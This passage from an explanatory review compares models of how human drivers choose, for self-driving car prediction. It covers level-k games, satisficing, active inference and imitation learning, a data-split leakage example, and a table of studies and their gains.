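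Models from behavioural game theory assume that drivers reason about one another only to a limited depth. In a *level-k* model, a level-0 driver follows a simple habit, such as keeping the same speed. A level-1 driver assumes other drivers are level-0 and responds to that, a level-2 driver assumes they are level-1, and so on. If two cars are heading for the same gap, a level-1 driver gives way, expecting the other to keep going, while a level-2 driver goes, expecting the other to give way. Two level-2 drivers may therefore both go. This misunderstanding can't happen in Sadigh's model, where the human always knows the car's plan.

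Sarkar's thesis, *Empirical Game Theoretic Models for Autonomous Driving* (2022), builds thirty models of this general kind by combining different ways of setting up the game with different ways of solving it. It compares their fit and predictive accuracy on recordings of ordinary traffic, which makes it one of the broadest comparisons on shared data. Because all thirty models are games, the comparison is mainly about how drivers reason about each other and doesn't test whether a game predicts better than Sadigh's simpler driver model.

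In a thesis using three datasets, Sarkar also tested the linear reward more directly against a rival, estimating whether road users combine safety and progress as a weighted sum or by satisficing. Only satisficing allows for a gap that a driver refuses however much time it would save. Sarkar found that people combine the two aims differently in different situations, which counts against using one fixed set of weights everywhere.

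### Giving up the weighted sum, or the reward

A neural network can replace the weighted sum without changing the rest of the noisily rational model. In the Google Maps study, this barely improved predictions of car routes. In a merge, however, speed and distance may interact more strongly.

The network's reward is harder to interpret than a list of weights. The effect of closeness on the reward may depend on every other feature, so an engineer has to recalculate it for each situation. The ambiguity that Skalse and Abate describe is also worse when the reward can take almost any form.

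*Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, changes what the driver is trying to achieve. The driver expects certain observations, such as a clear road ahead, and chooses the plan π with the lowest expected free energy:

G(π) = −E[log P(o)] − expected information gain

P(o) is high for observations o that the driver prefers, so the first term works much like a cost function. The second term favours actions that reduce uncertainty. For example, a driver might edge sideways behind a truck to see past it, even though this brings no immediate gain in speed or safety. Sadigh's probing car had a similar reward for information, but in active inference the human driver has one.

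A reward maximiser who can't see what is ahead of a truck also benefits from edging out to look before deciding whether to pass, so edging out would not by itself be evidence for active inference. The theories' predictions differ when the information can't affect any later choice. To test this, a researcher could tell a driver to stay behind the truck whatever happens and see whether the driver still edges out to look.

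Finally, a predictor can do without a reward. In *imitation learning*, a program learns directly from recordings which action follows which situation. Banerjee and colleagues consider this effective when data is plentiful and the new situations resemble the old ones, and they cite successes in highway driving. They argue that in other cases a model needs stronger assumptions about how people choose.

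Sun and colleagues compared their prospect-theory model with a neural network, whose accuracy depended heavily on how they divided the data. They cut their 67 encounters into 2,680 one-second windows, 40 per encounter. When they divided the windows at random between training and testing, the network predicted 97% of decisions correctly. When they kept whole encounters together, it predicted only 65% correctly, well below the 81.82% of the simple arrival-time rule. In the random division, almost every test window came from an encounter in the training data, and the correct answer was the same throughout that encounter. The network could therefore score highly by recognising the encounter, without learning how drivers decide.

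This small network had far too little data to represent modern predictors, which train on much larger collections of traffic. But more recordings don't solve the problem of predicting how a driver will respond to the self-driving car's own actions. Suppose 60 out of 100 drivers would make room for a car that cut in. Human drivers can usually tell which ones, and merge in front of 57 of the 60 but only 3 of the other 40. In the recordings, the driver behind then makes room in 95% of merges. A self-driving car that relied on this figure and cut in without the same judgement would find room only 60% of the time.

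A reward model fitted to the same recordings can make the same mistake, by underestimating how much drivers mind being cut up. Its advantage is that its predictions follow from explicit preferences, so an engineer can check whether a prediction makes sense for a manoeuvre that is rare in the data. With a directly trained predictor, the engineer has to try the manoeuvre on real drivers or trust that the recordings covered it.

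The studies in the table used different data and measures, so their gains can't be ranked against one another.

| Claim relaxed | Study and data | Gain over the baseline | Extra parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every option counts separately | Bobu and colleagues: 37 people choosing paths on a grid | Predicted 47.5% going left, against 23% for standard noisy rationality; the real figure was 41% | One, the width of the similarity curve |
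| The model is always equally reliable | Tian and colleagues: simulation and real traffic | Less conservative than traditional safety methods; not a test of predictive accuracy | Two unknowns, estimated during the encounter |
| Drivers weigh risk accurately | *When Humans Aren't Optimal*: 30 people answering questions about a yellow light | Log error of −5.7, against −3.3 for noisy rationality | Five |
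| Drivers weigh risk accurately | Sun and colleagues: 67 roundabout encounters | 95.45% correct, against 81.82% for an arrival-time rule; no comparison with undistorted risk | Two |
| The planning horizon is fixed | Ozkan and Ma: 270 simulator drives by one person | No fixed-horizon figure to compare with | Probabilities for three horizons |
| Drivers attend to everything | Banerjee and colleagues: simulated drivers only | Fits better than inverse reinforcement learning, on behaviour its own model generated | One for each attention bias |
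| Drivers foresee each other's plans | Sarkar: recordings of ordinary traffic | Thirty game models compared with one another | Depends on the model |
| The reward is a weighted sum | Google Maps study: car trips | 0.7 percentage points more exact route matches than a linear reward | All the network's parameters |
| Drivers have a reward | Sun and colleagues: the same 67 encounters | 65% correct on new encounters, against 81.82% for the arrival-time rule; no comparison with a linear reward alone | All the network's parameters, but no reward weights |
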